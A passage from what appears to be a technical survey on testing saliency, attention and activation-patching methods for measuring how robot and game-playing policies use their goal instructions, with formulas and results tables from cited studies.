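This mixed derivative measures how much the goal changes the policy's response to the state, not how much it changes the action. The policy $a = g - s$ moves towards its target coordinates, so its action changes one-for-one with the goal, but its map, the derivative with respect to $s$, is $-1$ for every goal. In the earlier bowl-reaching example, $F = s \times g$, that derivative is $g$, so the map changes with the instruction.

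Robots that find objects with a camera are closer to the second example, because they must get the named object's position from the image. But where objects hardly move between episodes, as in LIBERO, a policy could learn one fixed location for "stove" and go there without using the stove's pixels, so its map might never highlight the stove even though it follows the instruction. The two goals should also require different movements in the current state, or even a policy that follows instructions may produce similar maps.

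### Pixel gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest map is the gradient of the chosen output $S$ with respect to the image $x$:

$$M(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}.$$

These maps often look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this happens because the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. They changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

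$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

They chose the settings by eye. A noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well for most images, and increasing the number of copies beyond 50 made little visible difference.

Averaging can also help with saturation, because some of the noisy copies may land where the output is steep. The derivative of the earlier policy $a = \tanh(10(g-s))$ almost vanishes at a distance of 1. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.4 to the state raises the size of the expected average derivative to about 0.1. However, with 50 samples, there is about a 63% chance that none lands in the steep region (within 0.1 of the switch), so the estimate would vary greatly from run to run.

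The noise that SmoothGrad adds gives half of the noisy copies of a black pixel a negative brightness, which no camera produces. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples, and puts the proportion as high as 12.6%.

Smilkov and colleagues also tested whether a map can separate two objects in one image, such as a cat and a dog. They computed a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. In their examples SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the other methods, again judged by eye. Their test kept the input and changed the output. The version for a goal-conditioned policy keeps the image and the output and changes the goal:

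$$D(x) = \hat{M}(x, g_1) - \hat{M}(x, g_2).$$

Both maps should use the same noise samples, or sampling differences will look like effects of the goal. Rescaling the maps separately is also better avoided, since it hides any difference in their overall strength. Capping extreme values at the 99th percentile, as Smilkov and colleagues do, makes a map easier to read but can also remove real differences.

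### Blurring part of the image

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a gradient can point towards images that would never occur in the game. They blurred one small patch at a time instead and measured how much the agent's output changed. For a frame $I$ and a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I) \odot M_{ij},$$

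where $A(I)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame and $M_{ij}$ is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades over a few pixels. The saliency of the patch is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the vector of logits for the possible actions. Earlier frames stay as they were. The frames are 80 pixels square and the patch centres are five pixels apart, so one map takes 256 extra passes through the network.

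This score measures the effect of a small intervention on the input, but it can miss parts of the image that the agent uses. Blurring a patch of uniform colour changes nothing, and if two parts of the image carry the same information, blurring either one may have no effect. As with logit gradients, the score also includes changes common to every logit, which don't affect the action probabilities. Subtracting the mean logit first would remove these shared changes. Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because they gave sharper maps.

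The researchers tested the method on agents that had a cue of known importance. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and wrote the expert's most likely action into a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. Control agents received random hints. Both kinds of agent played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by how they played. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents that could use them.

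When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy. That rose to 58.1% after they saw the maps. The hints work much like an instruction written on the screen, so this result is good evidence that a blur map can reveal a goal channel that a policy relies on heavily. The experiment does not test finer interpretations, such as what strategy an agent is following.

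Greydanus and colleagues also offered several of these interpretations. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The saliency map for the agent's value estimate highlighted the far left of the wall until the tunnel was finished. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

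### Testing explanations based on maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test such interpretations. From 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for game-playing agents, they found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims:

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
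|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation, such as blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treated a salient region as something the agent was focusing on. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Three claims had further evidence, including one that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it.

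Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers write each claim in the form "a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour." The experimenter changes the state of the game in a way that should leave the claimed pattern intact and checks whether it does. They changed the game state rather than the pixels because editing pixels can produce frames that the game never would, and a network's response to those frames may mean little. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object. They measured each object's saliency as the average within a box around it and repeated the tests with gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

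Their first test was whether the Breakout tunnel remains salient wherever it is, as it should if the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, did not reproduce the original pattern on the other side. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location, which rules out the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in the usual place, because the test measured saliency, not where the ball went.

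The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to decide where to go. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000, and ran each version 50 times for up to 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, but the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in normal play.

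The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but its intensity gave little indication of how much harm a given change would do. For object-masking maps, the correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but in their table only the smallest is insignificant.

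The third test examined whether enemies near the player were more salient, as they seemed to be, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for close threats. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-masking maps showed no consistent link between saliency and distance. In the blur maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations between saliency and distance of $-0.19$ to $-0.32$ for the five enemies. But when the experimenters changed the enemies' positions directly, the blur-map correlations ranged from $-0.13$ to $0.13$. Something else that varied during play, such as the part of the maze the player was in, could have produced the original pattern.

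Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools and should not serve as explanations. Many different internal representations can produce the same map, and people watching the game tend to choose the one that fits their own idea of how to play. A map can suggest that the score or the tunnel is worth investigating, but it takes an experiment to find out what the agent does with it. The tests show that convincing interpretations can be wrong, but they covered two games and agents from one training algorithm, so they do not show how often this happens.

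The same procedure works for an instruction. Suppose the bowl is salient when the instruction names it, and an experimenter wants to test whether the policy finds the named object and moves the arm there. The experimenter can swap the bowl with another object while keeping the instruction, then restore the scene and change the instruction to name a different object. If the highlight stays where the bowl was after the first change, the policy may be responding to a location. If it stays on the bowl after the second, the policy may be responding to an object that is usually the target.

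### Comparing maps across conditions

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) used saliency maps more systematically than earlier work and found that they could match differences in behaviour. For each agent, the study added up the saliency within each object to calculate that object's share. It used the same 50 images for every agent, so the size and colour of the objects were the same in every comparison. Its main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

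In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, ended training with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks. Agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly, had about 20%. When the bricks were recoloured, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall instead had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so DQN and QR-DQN were not sensitive to every colour change. Gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps also showed their heavy reliance on the bricks.

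They found a similar match in a version of Pong with two balls. Over 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one ball, agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. In both games the evidence came from comparing agents under controlled conditions and then checking their behaviour. Comparing one policy's maps under two goals is also a controlled comparison, because the image is identical in both.

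### How far attention moves when the instruction changes

*DERAIL* (2026) makes this comparison with attention maps in OpenVLA-OFT. The measurement takes the last layer of the language model and records how the positions that produce the action divide their attention among the image patches. Within each camera view, the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the weights on patch $j$ under two instructions, the distance between the maps is their total variation:

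$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lvert p_j - q_j \rvert.$$

A value of 0.15 means that 15% of the attention on the image would have to move to turn one map into the other.

The test used four tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite. The robot carried out each task for 24 steps, and the experimenters then swapped in each of the other three instructions without changing the image or the robot's state. This gave 12 comparisons, which they also made at the starting state:

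| Camera | Start | After 24 steps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person | 0.156 | 0.084 | 46% |
| Wrist | 0.162 | 0.074 | 55% |

The distance fell in all 12 comparisons for both cameras. The attention maps still changed with the instruction after 24 steps, but about half as much as at the start. However, the evidence is weaker than 12 out of 12 suggests, because the comparisons come from only four runs and one starting layout, and the starting figures come from six distinct pairs of instructions.

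Total variation also does not depend on where the attention moved, so a shift from the bowl to the stove counts the same as a shift between two patches of bare table. In two examples that *DERAIL* illustrates, the attention stayed mostly on the gripper and the previous target after the instruction named a new one. Some of the decline may have a harmless cause, such as the arm's movement taking the new target out of the wrist camera's view. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning would provide a useful comparison. If that also moved the maps by 0.07, the distance after 24 steps would not measure the policy's response to a new goal.

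### When gradient and attention maps disagree

A smaller shift in attention need not mean that the instruction has less effect on the action. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, changed the hidden states of π0.5 and found that gradient maps registered the change while attention maps hardly did. Each transformer layer adds an update $\Delta h^k$ to the hidden state. In the last six layers of the action expert, their method adds a running average of the updates instead:

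$$m^k = \beta\, m^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta h^k,$$

where $\beta$ varies between 0.25 and 0.55 with the robot's recent motion. They wanted to carry information about the task object from earlier layers through to the action.

They then measured the object's share of the saliency in two ways. For the gradient map, with $g(p)$ as the size of the gradient at pixel $p$, the share is

$$S_{\text{grad}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{object}} g(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{image}} g(p)}.$$

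The attention share has the same form, with the attention weight on each image token in place of $g(p)$. On LIBERO-PRO, the average gradient share on the task object rose under all five types of task change. The attention share stayed close to its original value across the layers.

A masking test supported the gradient maps. Zhao and colleagues replaced the object's pixels with the image's average colour and measured the relative change in the last layer's hidden state. This change was 0.056 for the original policy and 0.087 with their method. As controls, they masked a background patch of similar size or the same number of scattered pixels. Masking the object had 1.81 times the effect of the stronger control in the original policy and 1.98 times with their method, which implies that the stronger control's effect also grew, from about 0.031 to 0.044. So the hidden state became more sensitive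 to the image in general and only slightly more selective for the object.

The two kinds of map disagree partly because the method changes what happens to a layer's output after the layer has computed its attention weights, so it can affect only the weights in later layers, and only indirectly. A gradient is computed through every step from the pixels to the action, including the changed one. A gradient or masking map is therefore better for finding which pixels influence an action. An attention map is more useful for finding where a particular layer reads its information, but the policy may use that information differently even if the map stays the same. Comparing the actions that *DERAIL*'s policy predicts under the two instructions would show directly whether the action had also become less responsive.

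The gradient map still depends on which output is differentiated. Zhao and colleagues averaged the predicted block of actions into one vector $u$ and differentiated the component of $u$ along its own direction. This component has the same gradient as the length of $u$, so the map shows which pixels would make the movement larger or smaller. A pixel that would turn the arm sideways without changing the size of the movement scores zero, even though the sideways change is what matters when the instruction determines whether the arm should move to an object on the left or one on the right.

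A larger gradient share on the object did not reliably bring more success either:

| Change to the task | Original π0.5 | With STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Object appearance | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Object positions | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Task | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Surroundings | 65.8% | 65.0% |

The figures for STAR come from 500 episodes each, so only the gain on changed tasks is clearly larger than the noise. Better use of the instruction might explain that gain, but the maps can't confirm it, because Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of the policy under the same instruction.

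A test of goal use could combine their masking with a change of instruction. Let $E(o, g)$ be the change in the predicted action when the experimenter masks object $o$ under instruction $g$. If the policy uses the instruction to choose between the bowl and the stove, then

$$E(\text{bowl}, g_{\text{bowl}}) > E(\text{bowl}, g_{\text{stove}}) \quad\text{and}\quad E(\text{stove}, g_{\text{stove}}) > E(\text{stove}, g_{\text{bowl}}).$$

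Each inequality compares the same mask on the same image, so an object's size or colour cannot cause the difference. When the noise is held fixed, a policy that ignores its goal input gives equal values on both sides, even if it responds strongly to the bowl.

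## Testing the method on agents whose use of the goal is known

Zhao and colleagues got different answers from gradient and attention maps of the same robot policy and needed a masking experiment to decide between them. Nobody knows in advance how much a trained policy uses its instruction, so a surprising score may reflect either the policy or a fault in the method. Researchers can look for such faults by first testing the method on networks whose use of the goal they already know.

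### Randomising the weights

The check that takes the least compute replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, so it needs no new training. An attribution that explains the network's behaviour should then change, because the weights hold what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained network, produces pictures much like some popular saliency maps.

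They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original, using the rank correlation between pixel scores (with and without their signs) and two measures of visual similarity. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

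Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which weights the features in a late layer by their average gradient. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute values of the scores still resembled the originals. But the rank correlation for the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation near zero after randomising only the last layer.

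The outline remains because integrated gradients assign a score of zero wherever the input matches the reference, regardless of the network's weights. In the earlier comparison of the stove and plate instructions, only "stove" could get a nonzero score, and the same would be true in a random network. Anyone running this test on a goal attribution should therefore compare the size and sign of the scores, because the input and reference already determine which words can have nonzero scores.

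The goal's share of the gradient has a different problem because the output of a random network also depends on the goal. In a linear policy with independent random weights, eight state coordinates and two goal coordinates, the goal's expected share is 20%. A policy that has learned to use its goal could have the same share, and randomising its weights would then leave the share unchanged on average.

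Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the test on agents for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods that alter the image and measure the effect:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square at a time with a single colour.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues introduced.
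- SARFA tries to count only the changes that are specific to the chosen action.
- RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results.
- LIME divides the image into segments and fits a linear model to the effect of removing them.

Occlusion Sensitivity, SARFA and RISE passed. LIME passed on two of the three similarity measures, and Huber and colleagues attribute its poor result on the third to the segment borders, which stay the same whatever the weights. Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when they randomised the output layer, which matters most for the choice of action. Its formula adds up the changes in the outputs for all the actions. When they used only the change for the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the weights. Replacing the blur with black made hardly any difference.

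Rosynski and colleagues argue that the criticism of Guided Backpropagation does not apply to game-playing agents. In their games, its maps highlighted most of the important objects and looked clearer for better-trained agents. The maps also helped them find two programming errors in the part of an agent that estimates value. These results suggest that the maps depend on the weights to some extent, but the researchers judged the maps by eye and did not randomise any weights.

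### What a pass or a failure means

A sound method can fail the randomisation test. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, there is nothing else to highlight, so correct maps of a random network and a trained one may look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and built tasks that avoid the problem. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. A robot's camera image with one prominent object on the table could cause the same false failure.

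The test is also easy to pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a map of pure noise gets a nearly perfect score, because it doesn't correlate with any other map. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score well.

Binder and colleagues add that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. After they randomised one of its layers, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay partly the same too. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above them. Their theorem covers two groups with the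 same number of activations, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. The chance that both contribute positively to a randomly weighted unit and the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%.

They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights, but that it should not be used to rank methods that pass. Researchers still sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity of its maps after randomisation as a sign that they show what the model sees, although noise would also give low similarity.

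### A policy that cannot use the goal

For a goal-blind policy, the goal's score should be zero or close to it. The easiest way to make such a policy is to take an ordinary one and add a line of code that replaces every instruction with the same fixed sentence. The user's instruction then has no effect on the actions, so its exact attribution is zero under any method that measures changes in the output.

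Attention mass fails this test because the network still attends to the fixed sentence. If the original policy placed 5% of its attention on that sentence, the goal-blind version does too. Gradients also fail if they are taken with respect to the embeddings inside the network, after the replacement. They then measure how the action would change if the fixed sentence changed, but the user cannot change it.

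In a harder control, the goal input stays connected during training, but the trainer shuffles the goals among the recordings so that they carry no information about the actions. Adebayo and colleagues did the equivalent with image labels. They trained networks on randomly shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy on the training images, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in the image.

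The networks reached high training accuracy by memorising the random labels, and a large policy trained on shuffled goals could likewise memorise which random goal came with which recording and use it. The measurer should therefore swap goals in new states and confirm that the actions stay the same. The same check applies to a policy trained without any instruction, such as the vision-only one that Lian and colleagues provide as a ready-made control. It never learned to ignore words, so its actions may change if someone gives it a real instruction, and a score above zero may be correct.

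Goal-blind policies will rarely score exactly zero, so the researcher needs to know how much their scores vary. Suppose the researcher trains 19 goal-blind policies from different random starting weights, then scores the policy of interest. If that policy is also goal-blind and otherwise comparable, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19. This is practical for a small simulated agent but would take a lot of compute for a large VLA.

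### A policy that uses the goal by a known amount

A method that gives zero to every policy would pass the goal-blind test, so testing also requires policies that use their goals. Yona and Greenfeld did something similar for image classification in their other tasks. They added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. These tasks show which object a method should highlight, but not how strongly.

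Mixing two policies gives a known amount. The following numbers are an illustration. One policy follows its goal and takes a certain action with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.1 under another. The other policy is fixed and takes the action with the same probability under both. With weight $w$ on the goal-following policy, the mixture is

$$\pi_w(a \mid g) = w\,\pi_{\text{following}}(a \mid g) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{fixed}}(a).$$

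The fixed part is the same for both goals, so changing the goal shifts the probability by $w(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.8w$. A usable method should at least rank the mixtures by $w$.

To try some scores on this test, let the goals be target positions $g = +1$ and $g = -1$, with the agent at $s = 0$ and moving right as the action. The goal-following policy takes this action with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.2(g-s)})$, which is 0.9 for the first goal and 0.1 for the second. The fixed policy takes it half the time.

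| Weight $w$ | Probability under first goal | Probability under second goal | Shift | Gradient at first goal | Goal's share of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 50% |

The gradient of the probability ranks all four policies correctly but underestimates the shift. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 between the goals gives 0.4 for the last policy, half the true value. Integrated gradients of the probability, with the second goal as the reference, equal the shift exactly. The goal's share cannot rank the policies, because $w$ scales the derivatives for the goal and the state equally. The share would rise with $w$ if the fixed policy also responded to the state.

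The gradient's success here depends on all the mixtures containing the same goal-following policy. Suppose another policy also has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the two goals, but switches between them very steeply at $g = s$:

$$0.1 + \frac{0.8}{1+e^{-20(g-s)}}.$$

With $w = 1$, its gradient at the first goal is about 0.00000003. With $w = 0.25$, the gentle policy has a gradient of 0.05, so the gradient ranks the two policies in the wrong order. A good test set should therefore include policies that respond to the goal in different ways.

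Attention mass needs a different set-up. If a weighted coin decides which of the two policies acts, $w$ has no effect on the attention weights inside the goal-following network, so attention mass would fail automatically. A fairer test trains a separate network for each $w$ on recordings in which the goal-following policy chose a fraction $w$ of the actions and the fixed policy chose the rest. The trained networks only approximate this mixture, so the measurer should swap the goals to find how much each network's actions actually shift before comparing that shift with the attention mass.

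### Deleting the words that rank highest

Researchers who have only an ordinary trained policy often use a deletion test instead. They remove the inputs that the method ranks highest and measure the change in output. If $\ell_{-k}$ is the instruction without its $k$ top-ranked words, the drop in the probability of the original action is

$$\pi(a \mid s, \ell) - \pi(a \mid s, \ell_{-k}).$$

If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked words should produce a large drop, and keeping only those words should produce a small one.

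Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used both tests on two agents that follow written directions through photographs of buildings, the transformer Rec-VLN-BERT and the recurrent network EnvDrop. Both agents remember earlier steps. If the instruction begins "go to the living room", removing "living" at the second step may change nothing because the agent has already stored it. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the words from the first step onward and forced the agent along its original route up to the step being tested, so that it saw the same views.

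They removed about as many words as people had marked as relevant to each step. This was 4 of about 30 tokens in one dataset, R2R, and 26 of about 113 in the other, RxR, for buildings absent from training. The table shows how often the agent's decision changed in those buildings:

| Method | Transformer, R2R | Recurrent, R2R | Transformer, RxR | Recurrent, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 28.7% | 21.3% | 47.2% | 38.5% |
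| Length of the weighted vectors | 29.4% | 26.7% | 49.7% | 43.2% |
| Gradient norm | 36.3% | 25.1% | 54.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 35.4% | 47.5% | 46.9% | 76.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 36.0% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 67.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 49.4% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Integrated gradients did best for the transformer on every measure and were about level with gradient × input for the recurrent agent. Attention weights were worst in three of the four columns and close to worst in the fourth. Keeping only the top four words gave similar results for the transformer on R2R. Its decision changed 31.1% of the time with the words picked by integrated gradients and 47.0% with those picked by attention.

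Chen and colleagues conclude that attention does not faithfully explain either agent. Their results support a ranking of the methods but include no figures for deleting random words. If deleting four random words changed 25% of the transformer's decisions, attention's 28.7% would be barely better than chance. If it changed only 5%, attention would be useful despite coming last. The test may also favour methods with signed scores. Attention weights and gradient norms are never negative, so a word that counts against the chosen action can rank near the top, and removing it makes the action more likely.

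They also deleted the words that people had marked, on steps where the agent was on the expert's route. In new R2R buildings, this changed 36.7% of the transformer's decisions, while deleting the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients changed 49.1%. For the recurrent agent, the figures were 28.3% and 50.2%. So a ranking that matches human judgement may not be the one that best describes the agent.

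Even a perfect result would show only that the method ranks the words correctly. Doubling every word's score, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking unchanged, so a method could pass while greatly exaggerating the instruction's total effect. The mixed policies test whether the method measures that total correctly.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting words or pixels can produce an input unlike anything in training, and so can using an unfamiliar reference goal. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the deleted part carried no useful information. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by averaging the results of cutting words out and of replacing them with a special token.

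Huber and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of replacement can matter. They ran the test in reverse, starting with a fully altered game screen and restoring about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, with the highest-ranked first. They avoided ordinary deletion because it is too similar to how these methods make their maps. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They altered the screen with either black or random pixels and measured two outputs, the action's advantage over the alternatives and its overall value. These are the average areas for Pac-Man:

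| Method | Advantage, black | Advantage, random pixels | Value, black | Value, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 1.23 | −0.52 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| RISE | 0.21 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| LIME (SLIC segments) | 0.67 | −0.36 | 2.47 | 0.62 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

With black pixels, every method beat a random map. SARFA was best for the advantage and Occlusion Sensitivity was best for the value. With random pixels, these two methods did worse than a random map for the advantage and the value. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map had the highest average score for the advantage with random pixels, although the scores varied widely between states.

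The black-pixel results looked good partly because SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity had also used black to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched SARFA to blurring, its Pac-Man score for the advantage with random pixels rose from −0.74 to 1.12, but its scores with black pixels fell to about the level of a random map. No method did well on all four measures, even though Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen ones that scored well on this same kind of test.

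Binder and colleagues found that deletion and weight randomisation tests can conflict. In their deletion test, they replaced the top-ranked patches of photographs with blurred copies, which look less artificial than black squares. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients. They concede that even blurred patches make an image somewhat implausible. A method that mainly finds edges could also do well here if the classifier uses the edges of the main object.

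*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses deletion and insertion scores for newer game agents. The paper's own method trains a network to find pixels that lead the agent to its chosen action when the rest of the frame is hidden. Filling the hidden part with the game's background worked best. The network's training objective is close to what an insertion test measures, so a high insertion score is weaker evidence for this method than for one not trained on that objective.

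When the goal is an instruction, the experimenter can avoid unfamiliar inputs by replacing a word with another valid one, just as another valid goal can serve as the reference. If a method ranks "stove" highest, the experimenter can compare the effect of changing it to "plate" with the effect of changing a low-ranked word, such as "bowl" to "bottle" in a scene that contains both.

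## Gradient estimates checked by activation patching

Swapping a word in an instruction shows whether the word affects the action, but not which parts of the network carry the effect. Researchers find those parts with activation patching, which swaps an internal activation instead of a word. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

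Suppose the clean instruction is "put the mug on the left plate" and the corrupted one says "right". The experimenter then makes three runs:

1. The policy runs on the clean instruction, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. The policy runs on the corrupted instruction with the same image. A flow-matching policy also needs the same noise and refinement step. The experimenter records a score $M$ for the output.
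3. The policy runs on the corrupted instruction again, but at one layer $\ell$ the experimenter overwrites the activation with the stored clean one. The later layers compute their results from there.

The effect of the layer is the change in score between the last two runs:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M\big(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big) - M\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big).$$

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the original behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the policy needs the clean one. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that these tests can give opposite results. If two layers each carry the word "left" and the policy needs only one of them, restoring either layer brings back the original action, while corrupting either one alone leaves the action unchanged. If the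 policy needs both, restoring only one doesn't bring back the original action, but corrupting only one is enough to change it.

### The linear estimate and its cost

Activation patching takes a new forward pass for every activation tested. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a faster estimate. With $\delta = a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}$, a Taylor expansion of the score around the corrupted activation gives

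$$M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}} + \delta) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}) = \delta^\top \nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $\delta^\top \nabla M$.

The gradient estimate takes two forward passes, one for each instruction, and one backward pass through the corrupted run, which gives the gradient at every activation. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes however many activations there are. Exact patching takes two forward passes plus one per activation. Patching 32 whole layers therefore takes 34 forward passes, and patching each layer separately at 50 token positions takes 1,602. Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in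 GPT-2 XL.

### Five kinds of instruction change

Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They used versions fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, the benchmark's ten long tasks, and drew 10,000 steps at random from about 101,000 recorded ones. They kept the camera images and the robot's state and changed only the instruction:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "plate" becomes "platter" |
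| More general word | "stove" becomes "kitchen appliance" |
| Reversed direction | "left" becomes "right" |
| Absent object | "mug" becomes "trombone" |
| Empty instruction | no text at all |

They left out steps where a change did not apply, such as those where the instruction had no directional word. The empty instruction matches a condition that Grant and colleagues (2026) used to study task success.

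They patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the action module, where information from the instruction enters. The score was again the squared error of the predicted velocity. They computed the gradient estimate for every layer and ran exact patching on selected layers.

In both models, reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers, especially layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T. For all changes, GR00T's effects were mostly in layers 0 to 10 and alternated in a pattern that matches the placement of its cross-attention layers. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the first few layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. π0.5 responded slightly more to changed verbs than to changed nouns, while GR00T responded more to changed nouns.

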